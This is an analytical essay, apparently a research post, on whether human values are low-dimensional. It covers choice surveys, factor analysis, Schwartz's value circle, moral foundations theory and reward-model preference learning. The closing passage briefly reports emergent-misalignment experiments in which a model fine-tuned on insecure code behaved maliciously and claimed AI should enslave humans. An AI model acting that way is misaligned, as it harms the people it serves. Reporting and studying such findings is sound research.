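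The model assumes that everything a person values has a common unit. If someone's choices are circular, like those of the woman who ranked three flats by rent, commute and light, the model treats them as errors. The study therefore can't settle whether Walasek and Brown are right that people have no universal scale.

The estimates come from 574,282 choices by 896 people in the United States, or about 640 choices each. That is about four times the 150 comparisons after which Gunnar_Zarncke expected a learner's accuracy to level off, so data like these could support an elbow test. The multiples below are from the May 2025 version of the paper. Its abstract gives 3,358 respondents, which is everyone who passed the quality checks on the opening survey, while the abstract of a later revision by Benjamin and colleagues gives only the 896.

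The most valued aspects concern family, money and health, and typically have marginal utilities 5 to 20 times the average (geometric mean) across aspects. For parents, "Your children's health" is by far the highest, at 67 times the average. The ten highest aspects listed in the conference slides of Benjamin and colleagues all concern loved ones, including a partner's health and the ability to protect one's family. Life satisfaction has a marginal utility only about twice the average, and the other standard survey measures, such as how happy someone feels, are between 1.6 and 2 times the average. Status and prestige are near the bottom.

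The range of 5 to 20 doesn't apply to every aspect of family, money and health. Benjamin and colleagues used a computer to group the 126 aspects by the meaning of their wording. As multiples of the overall average, the group averages were 4.2 for family health and wellbeing, 2.7 for financial security, close to 1 for sleep, and 0.2 for trust in society.

The order of the aspects is also better established than the ratios between their values. No choice offered more than 8 points of one aspect against 1 point of another. If parents nearly always take 1 point of their child's health over 8 points of something ordinary, that choice alone shows only that the ratio is well above 8. The estimate of 67 also depends on chains of comparisons through aspects of intermediate value, and on the model's assumptions about error in the rare choices that go the other way.

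### How much the choices prove

The order holds up well when Benjamin and colleagues measure it in other ways. Measuring each aspect in standard deviations instead of points gives nearly the same ranking (rank correlation 0.992). People's ratings of each aspect's importance correlated at 0.84 with the logarithm of the marginal utilities, and the correlation rose to 0.93 when the question was how much else someone would give up for more of the aspect.

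Correcting for people's desire to look good leaves the ranking of aspects by marginal utility largely the same. People might, for example, say they care about their children's health because it would look bad not to. To measure this bias, Benjamin and colleagues asked respondents which aspects someone might downplay wanting for fear of looking bad. Aspects that scored high, such as earning more than the people around you, tended to have lower marginal utilities, but the scores explained only 15% of the variation. The correction may even go too far, since people can really want something that is also admirable to want.

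The low scores for public goods are harder to interpret. For "public" aspects, such as how fairly women are treated in the country, the instructions ask respondents to imagine two copies of Earth that differ only in the aspects on offer and that will both continue to exist whatever they choose. Respondents pick the one where they and their loved ones would rather live, ignoring the effects on everyone else. This makes sense for measuring personal wellbeing, but it removes much of the reason to care about a public good. Benjamin and colleagues take the low scores to suggest that altruistic concerns weigh less once people have to trade them against family and security. But for public aspects, the instructions had already told respondents to set most altruistic concerns aside.

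Some of the 126 aspects overlap, so the list isn't a count of separate attributes either. "The overall well-being of your family" and "Your family living a wonderful life" are both in the top ten, and few people could explain the difference. Benjamin and colleagues accept this overlap. They compare such aspects to bags of fruit and say they are estimating the value of the bags, not of the bananas and oranges inside. In the abstract of the later revision, they conclude that their respondents value three basic things above all: family, money and health.

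Someone could therefore cite the study as evidence that values have few attributes, but the aspects outside those three areas still have small weights, and they include sleep, purpose, friendship and being a good person. "Family" also combines many attributes, unlike a bank balance. A mother who wants her children to live happy lives presumably wants whatever makes those lives go well, which includes most of the listed aspects for each child.

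The study is clearer evidence against a narrower view, that people care only about their own life satisfaction. If they did, a respondent who followed the instructions would see no point in improving her child's health while her own life satisfaction stayed the same. But parents valued a point of their child's health more than thirty times as much as a point of their own life satisfaction. They may not have followed the instructions, though, because it is hard to imagine a child recovering from an illness without also imagining feeling better about life. A respondent may have chosen the recovery partly for that feeling.

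An earlier experiment avoids this objection because it doesn't ask anyone to hold happiness fixed. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues described pairs of hypothetical options and asked people which one they would choose and which would give them more wellbeing. The two answers usually agreed, but the disagreements were systematic, according to a later summary of the evidence by Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues, *What Do Happiness Data Mean?* (2021). As with Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets, carelessness alone wouldn't produce such a pattern, so certain considerations must regularly lead people to choose an option they don't expect to make them happiest.

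Predicted happiness is therefore a fairly good proxy for what people choose when nobody is optimising for it. Choices that go against it needn't all reveal other values, because people also choose things out of habit or pressure and later regret them. But a parent who moves to a duller town for a child's sake, expecting to be less happy there, doesn't seem to be making a mistake.

An overlapping group of economists had already tried to measure such tradeoffs in a 2014 survey of about 4,600 Americans. That survey described changes in words, such as "somewhat higher", instead of points, and didn't record how much of each aspect people already had. It too found high marginal utilities for family, health and security, but it put happiness and life satisfaction among the highly valued aspects as well. The high rank of family and health is therefore more certain than how far happiness and life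 satisfaction fall below the top.

### Levels and weights

Factor analysis is about how people's ratings vary together, while the tradeoff questions are about what each person would choose given her ratings. A small example shows how much these can differ. Five residents rate four aspects of their lives. All five have the same value function, which gives health a weight of 0.5, friendships 0.3, and savings and safety 0.1 each. The last row shows resident C again after a change in her life.

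| Resident | Health | Friendships | Savings | Safety | Plain average | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 29 | 28 | 31 | 30 | 30.6 |
| B | 39 | 42 | 41 | 38 | 40 | 40.0 |
| C | 48 | 50 | 52 | 50 | 50 | 49.2 |
| D | 59 | 58 | 61 | 62 | 60 | 59.2 |
| E | 72 | 71 | 68 | 69 | 70 | 71.0 |
| C, after months of overtime | 38 | 40 | 76 | 50 | 51 | 43.6 |

In the first five rows, every pair of aspects correlates at 0.97 or more. The first principal component explains about 99% of the variance and is nearly the plain average of the four ratings. Ranking the residents by this component, or by savings alone, gives the same order as their value function. The ratings are statistically almost one-dimensional, even though the value function has four attributes.

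No one could work out the weights from the ratings either. If the residents cared most about savings and least about health, the ratings and the component would be the same. To learn the weights, someone would have to ask C whether she would take ten points of health over ten points of savings.

When C works overtime, her savings rise by 24 points, and her health and friendships each fall by 10. Her average rises by a point, but her life gets worse by 5.6. The average is a tradeoff proxy, because its weights are wrong. Savings alone would be a subset proxy and would mislead more, because it would show a 24-point improvement. Both proxies looked accurate across the five residents only because none of them had gained one thing at the expense of another.

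Real ratings are much less uniform than these, but wealth or illness can make them rise and fall together, as wealth does in the example of the richer neighbourhoods. A cheerful person may also rate everything a little higher, and Bjørndal and colleagues mention a positive orientation towards life as one possible meaning of their general factor. All of this can happen regardless of how much of one good people would give up for another.

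The factor studies also leave out much of what people say they want most. None of the 37 Norwegian questions is specifically about money, physical health or the health of relatives. The question closest to the top of the American list is about how happy someone is with her relationship with her children. The six factors explain 33% of the variation in its answers, the lowest share for any of the 37 questions. This limits what we can learn about the value function from a general factor in people's feelings about their own lives, though it is not a fault in a study of those feelings.

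### When levels reveal what people want

Ratings do carry some information about weights, because people partly arrange their own lives. Benjamin and colleagues explain this in terms of supply and demand. If everybody could have the same mixtures of excitement and security, people with a taste for security would choose more of it, so a high level of security would go with a high marginal utility. If instead everybody had the same tastes but some people could get security more easily, those people would have plenty and gain little from more, so a high level would go with a low marginal utility.

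For many of the 16 core aspects that Benjamin and colleagues examine, people with lower levels value an improvement more. This suggests that circumstances explain much of the variation, although tastes matter too. To check this explanation, they asked respondents whether people who don't want more of an aspect already have plenty of it or simply don't value it. The answers gave the explanation moderate support, with a correlation of 0.41 between them and how steeply the value of an improvement declines as levels rise. The pattern also means that inferring someone's wants from her levels will often lead to the opposite of the right conclusion, since a lonely person may want company more than a popular one does.

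Demographic information doesn't help much either. Men and women gave almost the same average weights, except clearly on freedom from anxiety. Neither income nor education made a systematic difference. Yet individuals within each group differed a lot, so a proxy for one person's wants would have to learn from that person. Adjusting an average for age and salary would add little. People disagreed least about the standard wellbeing measures. Someone whose weight on one of these measures was one standard deviation above the typical respondent's valued a point of it only 1.8 to 2.6 times as much.

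Because the estimated weights depend on levels, they are also difficult to use as a target. They describe changes of at most eight points from where people were in 2022. If a government used them to decide its spending and raised everyone's financial security by 40 points, another point of security would probably be worth much less than before, but its weight in the formula would be the same. A government following the formula would keep prioritising financial security even after people wanted something else more.

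## What value surveys find, and what a statistical factor shows

Value surveys ask what people consider important, such as tradition, wealth or the welfare of strangers, so they come closer to measuring the value function than wellbeing studies, which ask people how their own lives are going. Researchers usually summarise the answers in two to six dimensions. The number depends on which questions they ask and on whether they compare people or whole countries, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that values are few. Even a well-established dimension does not show what would happen if someone tried to raise the score on one of the answers behind it.

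### Schwartz's circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as broad goals that guide people's lives across situations. His original theory has ten values, which *Schwartz Value Theory* summarises as two main conflicts. One is between self-enhancement (power, achievement and hedonism) and self-transcendence (benevolence, and universalism, a concern for everyone's welfare). The other is between openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) and conservation (tradition, conformity and security).

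Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Someone who cares a lot about one value tends to care about its neighbours too, as with achievement and power. Values on opposite sides conflict. For example, a manager who takes the credit for a colleague's work pursues achievement at the expense of benevolence.

Because the circle is continuous, researchers can divide it into any number of values, as *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* explains. In 2012, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divided it into 19 in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* and tested the new list on 6,059 people from ten countries. They report that each of the 19 values had its own pattern of correlations with other things they measured, which means the original ten had averaged away some real differences.

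The finer list of 19 values also works fairly well across cultures. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) surveyed 53,472 people and reliably measured 15 of the 19 values in the vast majority of groups. Results from China have been less consistent, according to *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*.

It would be easy to conclude that people have only two values, one for each axis. To see why this doesn't follow, suppose the circle were perfect. Give each value $i$ an angle $\theta_i$ and each person two coordinates, $a$ for self-transcendence and $b$ for openness to change. The importance she gives to value $i$, relative to the average person, is then

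$$x_i = a\cos\theta_i + b\sin\theta_i.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between two values is the cosine of the angle between them. On a circle of ten evenly spaced values, neighbours would correlate at 0.81 and opposites at −1. Two components would explain all the variance, whether the circle had 10, 19 or 1,000 values.

Even if two axes captured all the variation among the 19 values, they would organize the list without shortening it. Someone near the conservation end might want safe streets, polite children and the festivals she grew up with. The only way to give her "conservation" is to give her things like these, and more festivals won't make up for unsafe streets. There are therefore at least as many attributes to track as values on the list, even though the statistical dimension is two. In practice, the two axes also lose information, because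 each of the 19 values has its own correlations.

### Two dimensions between countries

The best-known claim that values have two dimensions comes from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. They place countries on a map using data from a European survey and the World Values Survey, which has interviewed representative samples in almost 100 countries since 1981. One dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which stress security, to self-expression values. They report that the two dimensions explain more than 70% of the variance between countries in ten indicators.

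That figure describes national averages, which can have a far simpler structure than individuals' answers. Suppose a survey has ten questions, and a single national influence accounts for 10% of the variance in the answers to each. The other 90% is specific to the person and the question. Across individuals, the answers to any two questions then correlate at only 0.10, and the first component explains 19% of the variance.

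Averaging the answers of 1,000 people in each country divides the personal part of the variance by 1,000 but leaves the national part unchanged. The averages correlate at 0.99, and the first component explains 99% of the variance, even though the questions and the people are the same as before.

Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong found a similar but less extreme drop with their questionnaire about general beliefs, from five factors among individuals to two among countries. The number can also rise, as in Schwartz's work, which has two axes for individuals and three for comparing cultures. A proxy fitted to national averages could therefore rank countries well and still be nearly useless for predicting what one resident wants.

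### Five moral foundations, then six

Moral foundations theory is openly pluralist. It holds that evolution prepared people to have several kinds of moral intuition, and that each culture builds its own rules on them. In 2004, the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In later versions of the theory, a concern counts as a foundation only if, among other things, people react quickly and emotionally to violations of it and it appears in many cultures.

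In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues split fairness into equality and proportionality, bringing the number of moral foundations to six. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) Valuing equality means wanting people to have roughly the same, and valuing proportionality means wanting harder workers to have more. Among 3,902 people in 19 countries, the two correlated only weakly, at 0.21 on average. The correlation ranged from −0.04 in Belgium, where knowing someone's view of equality didn't help predict their view of proportionality, to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates.

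This is good evidence for the split, but how Atari and colleagues built their questionnaire also made a tidy structure more likely. They began with 50 questions and dropped 14 that loaded on more than one factor. The remaining 36, six for each foundation, still did not perfectly fit a model in which each question loads on only one factor. One index of fit was 0.896, and ideally it should exceed 0.95, though Atari and colleagues describe the fit as good. A question about treating the human body like a temple loaded more strongly on authority than on purity, the foundation it was meant to measure.

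The number of foundations is unlikely to stay at six. Other candidates include liberty, honour, honesty, ownership and efficiency. The theory's founders have written that there "may be 74, or perhaps 122, or 27, or maybe only five" foundations, but certainly more than one.

Some researchers have instead tried to reduce the moral foundations to two categories, with care and fairness protecting individuals and the others binding groups together. Atari and colleagues found that the foundations don't fall into these categories everywhere, and suspect the sharp separation is peculiar to WEIRD societies.

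Six foundations is a small number, but a foundation is closer to one of Byrnes's innate drives than to a fully formed want. Atari and colleagues give the example of Brahmins in India who thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. The theory can connect this rule to purity, but nobody could work out the rule from a purity score. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* discusses a related problem, that people's general moral values are a poor guide to their everyday behavior.

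### Whether an answer means the same thing everywhere

Comparing the scores of two groups makes sense only if the questionnaire works in the same way in both. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. For a person in group $g$, the one-factor model of an answer to item $i$ becomes

$$x_i = \tau_{ig} + \lambda_{ig} f + e_i,$$

where the loading $\lambda_{ig}$ can now differ between groups and the intercept $\tau_{ig}$ is the average answer from people whose $f$ is zero. Researchers test for invariance in stages. Configural invariance requires the same items to belong to the same factors in every group. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance equal intercepts.

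Suppose a health campaign in one country has made "treat your body like a temple" a popular slogan. People there now score 0.6 points higher on the temple question, on average, than their concern for purity would predict. If the purity score averages six questions, the country's average rises by 0.1, although nobody there cares more about purity. The loadings may all be the same as in other countries, but one intercept is higher, so comparing the country's average with theirs would be misleading.

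Atari and colleagues used a method that tolerates some differences, as long as no more than 25% of a foundation's intercepts deviate. Six questions in 19 countries give 114 intercepts for each foundation. Care passed easily, with about 5% deviating. Loyalty passed at 24.6%, or 28 of the 114, so one more would have made it fail. Purity failed with 39.5%, and the temple question was the least consistent of its six. The loadings hardly varied, so the questions seem to measure related things everywhere, even where comparing the averages isn't safe.

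That is a clear improvement on the older questionnaire. Atari and colleagues cite a test of its 20-question version in 27 countries, which found that it didn't measure the foundations consistently enough across countries to compare their scores. In each of the first nine countries, the five-factor model produced a correlation above 1 between at least two foundations, which is impossible. This usually means that the model has more factors than the data can support. The questions came in a fixed order, though, which may have inflated the correlations.

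Other studies of the short version disagree with one another. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, couldn't recover the five factors from 1,496 students' answers to a Dutch translation. But *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD* found support for them in 30 societies, although the loadings of individual questions differed.

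A failure of invariance affects any proxy that relies on people's answers. If the loadings differ, the proxy needs new weights in each place, and if the intercepts differ, it needs a new baseline. But a clumsy translation could have the same effect, so a failure doesn't prove that values themselves depend on context. Passing the test shows only that researchers can measure people's disagreement on one scale, not that people agree.

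### Eighteen components for ownership

In *Ownership is (likely to be) a moral foundation*, Atari and Haidt (2023) argue that ownership should be added to the list of moral foundations. The theory would count it as one foundation, but judgements about who owns what vary in many ways.

In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 108 people in China 42 short property disputes. In one, somebody weaves a rabbit out of another person's grass, and in another, somebody makes a necklace out of another person's gold. Participants divided 100 points among the claimants according to how much the object belonged to each. Since the points have to add up to 100, a two-person dispute yields one independent number and a three-person dispute yields two, for a total of 55 per participant.

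The first three principal components explained 28.9% of the variance in these numbers, and it took 18 to explain 80%. If 108 people gave 55 unrelated answers with equal variances, the first three components would explain about 14%, and it would take about 28 to explain 80%. (It would take fewer than 44, which is 80% of 55, because a small sample always contains some accidental correlations.) So people's judgements about ownership have a common structure, but it is much weaker than a two-axis picture would suggest.

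People probably differ in fewer than eighteen stable ways. Each participant judged each dispute once and may have formed some of those preferences on the spot. Principal component analysis counts the resulting variation along with the stable differences.

The judgements also changed with the setting. On average, people gave the maker of the gold necklace 43 fewer points than the maker of the grass rabbit. A contextualist would expect this, since the same kind of work earns a different share depending on the material. A pluralist could explain it by adding the material's value to the list of attributes. We can't tell from these disputes which explanation is right, because the product and the activity change along with the material.

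In 14 of the 42 disputes, participants formed distinct camps. When someone forged a sword from another person's iron, one camp typically gave the smith 14 points and the other 70. A proxy that predicted the average would not match either camp's answers.

Xiao and colleagues also gave the disputes to 24 configurations of language models. On average, the models' answers were about as similar to people's answers as people's were to one another's. But the models' variance along the 18 human components was about a third of people's, and they formed no camps in any of the 14 disputes that divided people. When a couple who had shared a tent split up, one camp of people gave the original buyer about half the points and another gave her all of them, while the models converged on 70. The models also reduced the maker's share by only 21 points when the material changed from grass to gold. A model could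 therefore match people well on average while missing much of their disagreement and some of their sensitivity to context.

The number of components depends heavily on which questions a survey includes. If ten questions about care all correlate at 0.6, the first component explains 64% of the variance, whereas ten uncorrelated questions need eight components to reach 80%. Xiao and colleagues deliberately covered 13 types of dispute. Forty variations on the gold necklace would have needed fewer components, even though the participants would have cared about just as many things.

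### Three readings of a factor

A factor that appears in survey after survey could be any of three different things. Suppose Somerville asks residents to rate their sleep, their friendships and their work, and each pair of ratings correlates at 0.5. With each rating rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a one-factor model fits perfectly, with all three loadings at about 0.71, and the first principal component explains 67% of the variance.

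The factor might be a common cause of the ratings. This is how the psychologist Charles Spearman understood general intelligence. Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022), in *Guest Editors’ Introduction to The Special Issue “Network Psychometrics in Action”*, recount that in 1904 he reported that scores on different mental tests were all positively correlated, and later proposed a stable trait that gives rise to them. In Somerville, the trait might be a cheerful temperament, $f$, that raises every rating:

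$$x_i = 0.71 f + e_i.$$

Any two ratings share only $f$, so they correlate at 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.5. Many people would interpret the general factor of wellbeing the same way.

On another reading, the factor is a composite that someone calculates from the ratings, as statisticians calculate a price index from the prices of bread, rent and fuel. The composite doesn't cause the ratings, just as the index doesn't cause the price of bread, so the correlations between the ratings need another explanation, which doesn't have to be a single cause. Regular hours might help sleep and friendships, a calm boss might help sleep and work, and friendly colleagues might help work and friendships. If these three circumstances are unrelated and each rating is the equally weighted sum of the two that affect it, any two ratings have half their variance in common and again correlate at 0.5, even though no circumstance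 affects all three.

The third reading is that the items influence one another. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes how Han van der Maas and colleagues adapted a model of species that help each other thrive to explain the correlations between mental abilities. They called it mutualism. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason, for instance, and better reasoning makes it easier to learn words. Ability $x_i$ grows according to

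$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + \frac{a_i x_i}{K_i}\sum_{j \ne i} M_{ij}x_j.$$

Here $a_i$ is a growth rate, $K_i$ is the level that the ability would reach by itself, and $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps it. Growth stops when

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \ne i} M_{ij}x_j.$$

This last equation can also describe the Somerville ratings, with each rating measured from its average. Suppose that the three $K_i$ are unrelated and vary equally, and that every $M_{ij}$ is 0.2, so people who sleep better get on a little better with their friends, and so on. Adding the three equations shows that the sum of the ratings is 1.67 times the sum of the $K_i$. Subtracting one equation from another shows that the gap between two ratings is only 0.83 times the gap between their $K_i$. These mutual effects magnify what the ratings have in common and shrink the differences between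 them, which gives any two ratings a correlation of exactly 0.5.

These three explanations imply the same correlations between answers, so the correlations from a single survey can't distinguish them. If all the underlying quantities follow bell curves, the full set of answers also has the same distribution under all three. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* makes the same general point about intelligence, where network models can account for the correlations between tests without any latent variable.

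### Raising one rating

The explanations predict different results when someone intervenes. Suppose the city raises a resident's sleep rating by two standard deviations and keeps it there, without otherwise affecting her directly. The first row of the table shows the ratings to expect from a resident who already rates her sleep that highly without any intervention. The other rows show how the ratings change when the city raises one of them.

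| Situation | Sleep | Friendships | Work | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already sleeps well, any reading | +2 | +1 | +1 | +1.33 |
| Raised, common cause | +2 | 0 | 0 | +0.67 |
| Raised, composite | +2 | 0 | 0 | +0.67 |
| Raised, mutual influence | +2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |

If the factor is a common cause, the resident's temperament doesn't change, because it affects her sleep and not the other way around. A psychologist who estimated her temperament from the three ratings in the usual way would wrongly report a rise of 0.71 standard deviations. A high loading makes sleep a good gauge of temperament, but even with a loading of 0.95, raising her sleep rating wouldn't improve her temperament. Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal Goodhart.

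If the resident values sleep for its own sake and now sleeps better, the intervention has improved her life even though the latent variable hasn't changed, whereas it has achieved nothing if the city only coached her to give a higher number.

When the factor is a composite, it is defined as the average of the three ratings, so its 0.67 rise isn't a measurement error. The average may still have the wrong weights. If the resident cares far more about her friendships than about her sleep, the average is a tradeoff proxy, and it overstates what the city has done for her.

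If the ratings influence one another, better sleep helps her friendships and her work, which then help each other. Her friendship and work ratings each rise by an amount $d$ that satisfies $d = 0.2 \times (2 + d)$, so $d$ is 0.5. That is half the rise someone would expect from the correlation of 0.5. If the city stops keeping her sleep rating up, all three ratings should gradually return to their old levels.

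An official who believed this reading would look for the item that helps the others most. Atari and colleagues try something similar for moral foundations, treating them as a network and measuring how strongly each is connected to the rest. Equality was more central in WEIRD societies and proportionality elsewhere. But the connections are statistical associations, so a foundation could be central because it influences the others, because they influence it, or because something else affects them all.

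The difference grows when an optimiser raises whichever item is easiest to change, or all of them. If it directly raised all three ratings by two standard deviations, a common cause would not change, although the survey would look as if the resident's temperament had been transformed. If the target were a composite of the ratings, the same action would raise it fully.

### Evidence from change over time

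*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. Those who began with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and those who began as better reasoners gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model, in which each skill speeds up growth in the other, predicted these changes better than a model with a single general ability, which doesn't predict that effect.

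Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8. Their simulations suggested that data of this kind could have favoured the rival models if those had been true, so the method did not automatically favour mutualism. But neither study tested whether deliberately changing one skill changed the other, so an unmeasured influence, such as good teaching, might have contributed to both skills.

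These results concern intelligence, and values may work differently. But the Norwegian twin data also gave some reason to doubt that wellbeing has a single common cause. Atari and colleagues say researchers have largely not examined whether changing one moral foundation would change another.

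## What preference data and language models show

Value surveys ask people what matters to them in general, while developers of language models ask people to read two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. With enough of these choices, researchers can check how many dimensions a model needs to predict the next choice. Several studies have found that a few dimensions predict the choices fairly well. But these studies mostly count directions inside a language model that already encodes a lot of information about people, so a small count doesn't necessarily mean that the values themselves are few or simple.

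### How a reward model learns from choices

Suppose Somerville runs a chatbot and shows residents two answers to a question about rats. A reward model learns to score such answers. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$, given the prompt $x$, depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}.$$

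If two answers score 2 and 1, people should choose the first about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability it assigns to the choices people made. Developers then use the reward model as a proxy, training the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

Most of the network is a language model, which converts the prompt and the answer into a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$, called an embedding. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so $r(x,y) = w \cdot \phi(x,y)$. Abbeel and Ng's reward has the same form, but here the language model supplies the features, so nobody has to write the list.

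The weights $w$ define a direction in embedding space, and answers further along that direction score higher. The number of dimensions preferences have is then the number of such directions needed to predict people's choices.

### How many directions predict people's choices

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025), Luo, Yang and colleagues started with about 550,000 pairs of answers. For each pair, they subtracted the embedding of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one, then ran a principal component analysis on the differences. Embeddings from one of their models, Gemma-2B, have 2,048 numbers, so there are 2,048 components. They used each of the first 100 components as a reward model by itself and found most of the best ones among the first 40.

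The first component was the most accurate overall. It picked the preferred answer 73.5% of the time on a general benchmark, about the same as the 73.3% of an ordinary reward model built on the same embeddings. Other components were strong in particular areas. The tenth got 96% of the comparisons about humour right, while the ordinary model got 69%. There were only 80-odd such comparisons, and Luo and colleagues picked the best of 100 components after seeing the results. But if all 100 had chosen answers at random, the best would have scored only about 64%, so luck can't explain the 96%.

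The components mainly describe how the answers in each pair differ, and depend less on which answer people chose. A difference and its negative contribute equally to the variance, so the components would have been exactly the same if people had made the opposite choice in every pair. The choices matter more at the next step, when researchers decide which components to use and which end of each is good. Some of the choices came from GPT instead of people.

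A personalised reward model needs separate weights for each person, and nobody could learn 2,048 weights reliably from a handful of choices. A low-rank model gets round this by assuming that everyone's weights are mixtures of the same $r$ directions:

$$w_u = \sum_{i=1}^{r} k_{ui}\, w_i.$$

Only the $r$ coefficients $k_{ui}$ have to be learned for each person $u$. The rank $r$ is a statistical dimension, because it limits how many ways people can differ.

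Luo and colleagues built a model of this kind from their first 100 components and gave it five choices to learn a new taste from. Each taste was a category of test question, such as humour or scientific rigour, rather than a real person's taste. The model then correctly predicted 90% of the remaining choices, compared with 71% for the ordinary reward model. Accuracy rose as they added components and levelled off beyond about 100. With only three choices to learn from, models with fewer components sometimes did better, since each extra coefficient can be estimated wrongly.

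A hundred components is a small share of 2,048, but it is ten times the number Gunnar_Zarncke had in mind for the elbow test. The levelling off may also come from how the method sets the coefficients. It gives component $i$ a weight proportional to $e^{-L_i}$, where $L_i$ is the component's average error on the sample choices. A component that predicts every choice with certainty has an error of 0, and one that always gives even odds has an error of 0.69, so the perfect component gets only twice the weight of the useless one. Hundreds of poor components would therefore outweigh the good ones, even if a few of the later components were valuable.

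When Luo and colleagues replaced the components with 100 random directions, the best version of the method still reached 85%. Most of the improvement over the ordinary model therefore came from mixing many directions and using a few choices to weight them. With a larger model, Llama3-8B, the ordinary reward model got 84%, the better set of random directions 88% and the components 93%. The components are clearly better than random directions, but the results don't identify a small set of directions needed to describe everyone's preferences.

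Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, looked for embedding directions that people could recognise. They had a language model write reasons for choosing either of two options, group the reasons into themes, and name a dimension for each theme. Moral dilemmas produced dimensions such as privacy and social harmony, while films produced dimensions such as emotional depth and action. They then found the embedding direction that best matched each dimension.

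The researchers set the number of dimensions in advance, so it was not a finding. The table gives the share of variance these dimensions capture. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the largest share that any set of the same number of directions could capture.

| Domain | Named dimensions | Variance captured | Most that as many directions could capture |
|---|---|---|---|
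| Moral dilemmas | 10 | 15.1% | 26% |
| Films | 10 | 14.6% | 31% |
| Wines | 15 | 17.2% | 32% |
| Chatbot answers | 15 | 6.2% | 43% |

Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the variance from the embeddings of the options, without using anybody's choices, so these figures don't show that ten or fifteen dimensions are far too few. The embedding of a film reflects its director, cast and plot, and a viewer who only wants to laugh doesn't care about most of that. The dimensions could therefore miss 85% of the variance among films and still include everything that matters to her.

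Predicting people's choices is a better test of the dimensions. In two experiments, 450 people each made 20 choices about moral dilemmas and 449 each made 20 about films. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a model to each person's choices using only the ten named dimensions. It predicted choices left out of the fitting better than a model with ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for the dilemmas and 6.8 for the films.

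The named dimensions also predicted choices at least as well as the first ten principal components, although they captured only about half as much variance. Variance along a direction is thus a poor guide to how much people care about it. For example, access to clean water doesn't vary in a city where everybody has it, but people there still care about it.

Even so, these experiments don't show that ten dimensions are enough. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't report results for five or fifty dimensions, and their model's accuracy was still rising when the 20 choices ran out. Gunnar_Zarncke expected an elbow at 150 choices, far more than they used.

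Some participants could also correct the model's guesses about why they had made each choice. For films, one version of this feedback didn't improve the predictions, yet participants clearly preferred the resulting descriptions of their tastes. People's approval of a short, readable profile is therefore weak evidence that the profile is accurate.

### What training changes inside a model

Another way to look for a small number of dimensions is to compare a language model before and after training on human preferences. *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) did this with a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and 80 pairs of answers. For each pair, it measured how much more probable the preferred answer was than the rejected one under the original model. Copying the trained model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing the text) into a single layer of the original model increased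 this margin, especially when that layer was near the middle.

Chaudhury then reduced the activations at one layer to their four largest components before copying them. The average effect was practically the same (161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations), although according to the text these components hold only about 15% of the variance.

There are several reasons for caution. A table in the same paper gives a "variance ratio" of 0.986, which doesn't match the 15%. If the four components held nearly all the variance, we would expect them to have nearly all the effect. They are also components of the trained model's activations as a whole, not of the change that training made. Finally, it is unclear whether the training used preferences. Chaudhury describes it in one place as supervised fine-tuning, which normally means imitating example answers, and elsewhere labels it as a method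 that learns from choices.

*Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* cites Luo's and Chaudhury's results for the claim that a low-dimensional space "seems to capture most of the variation in preference alignment". Neither supports the claim as worded. Luo and colleagues' main results measure accuracy, not a share of variation, and Chaudhury's share is only 15%. It would be more accurate to say that a few directions can have most of the effect on a model's behaviour while accounting for little of the variance in its activity.

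Emergent misalignment is a more striking case of a small change with wide effects. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe experiments by Betley and colleagues, who trained a language model to write insecure code. The model then behaved maliciously on subjects unrelated to code, and its outputs even included the claim that AI should enslave humans. According to a commenter on the bottleneck post, one or a few directions in the residual stream control such a change. The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer of the model reads and updates.

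The commenter inferred that the model's whole understanding of morality occupies a very small subspace, and that the morality in its training data presumably has the same simple structure. This offers some hope, because if training a model to do one bad thing makes it worse in general, training it to be good in many ways might also make it good in ways that nobody trained. The commenter called this "emergent alignment".

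The objection about elephants applies here, because a model's direction for elephants works only if the rest of the model already contains information about elephants. The objector added that we therefore can't use the number of directions to predict how many examples a mind would need to learn about goodness from scratch.

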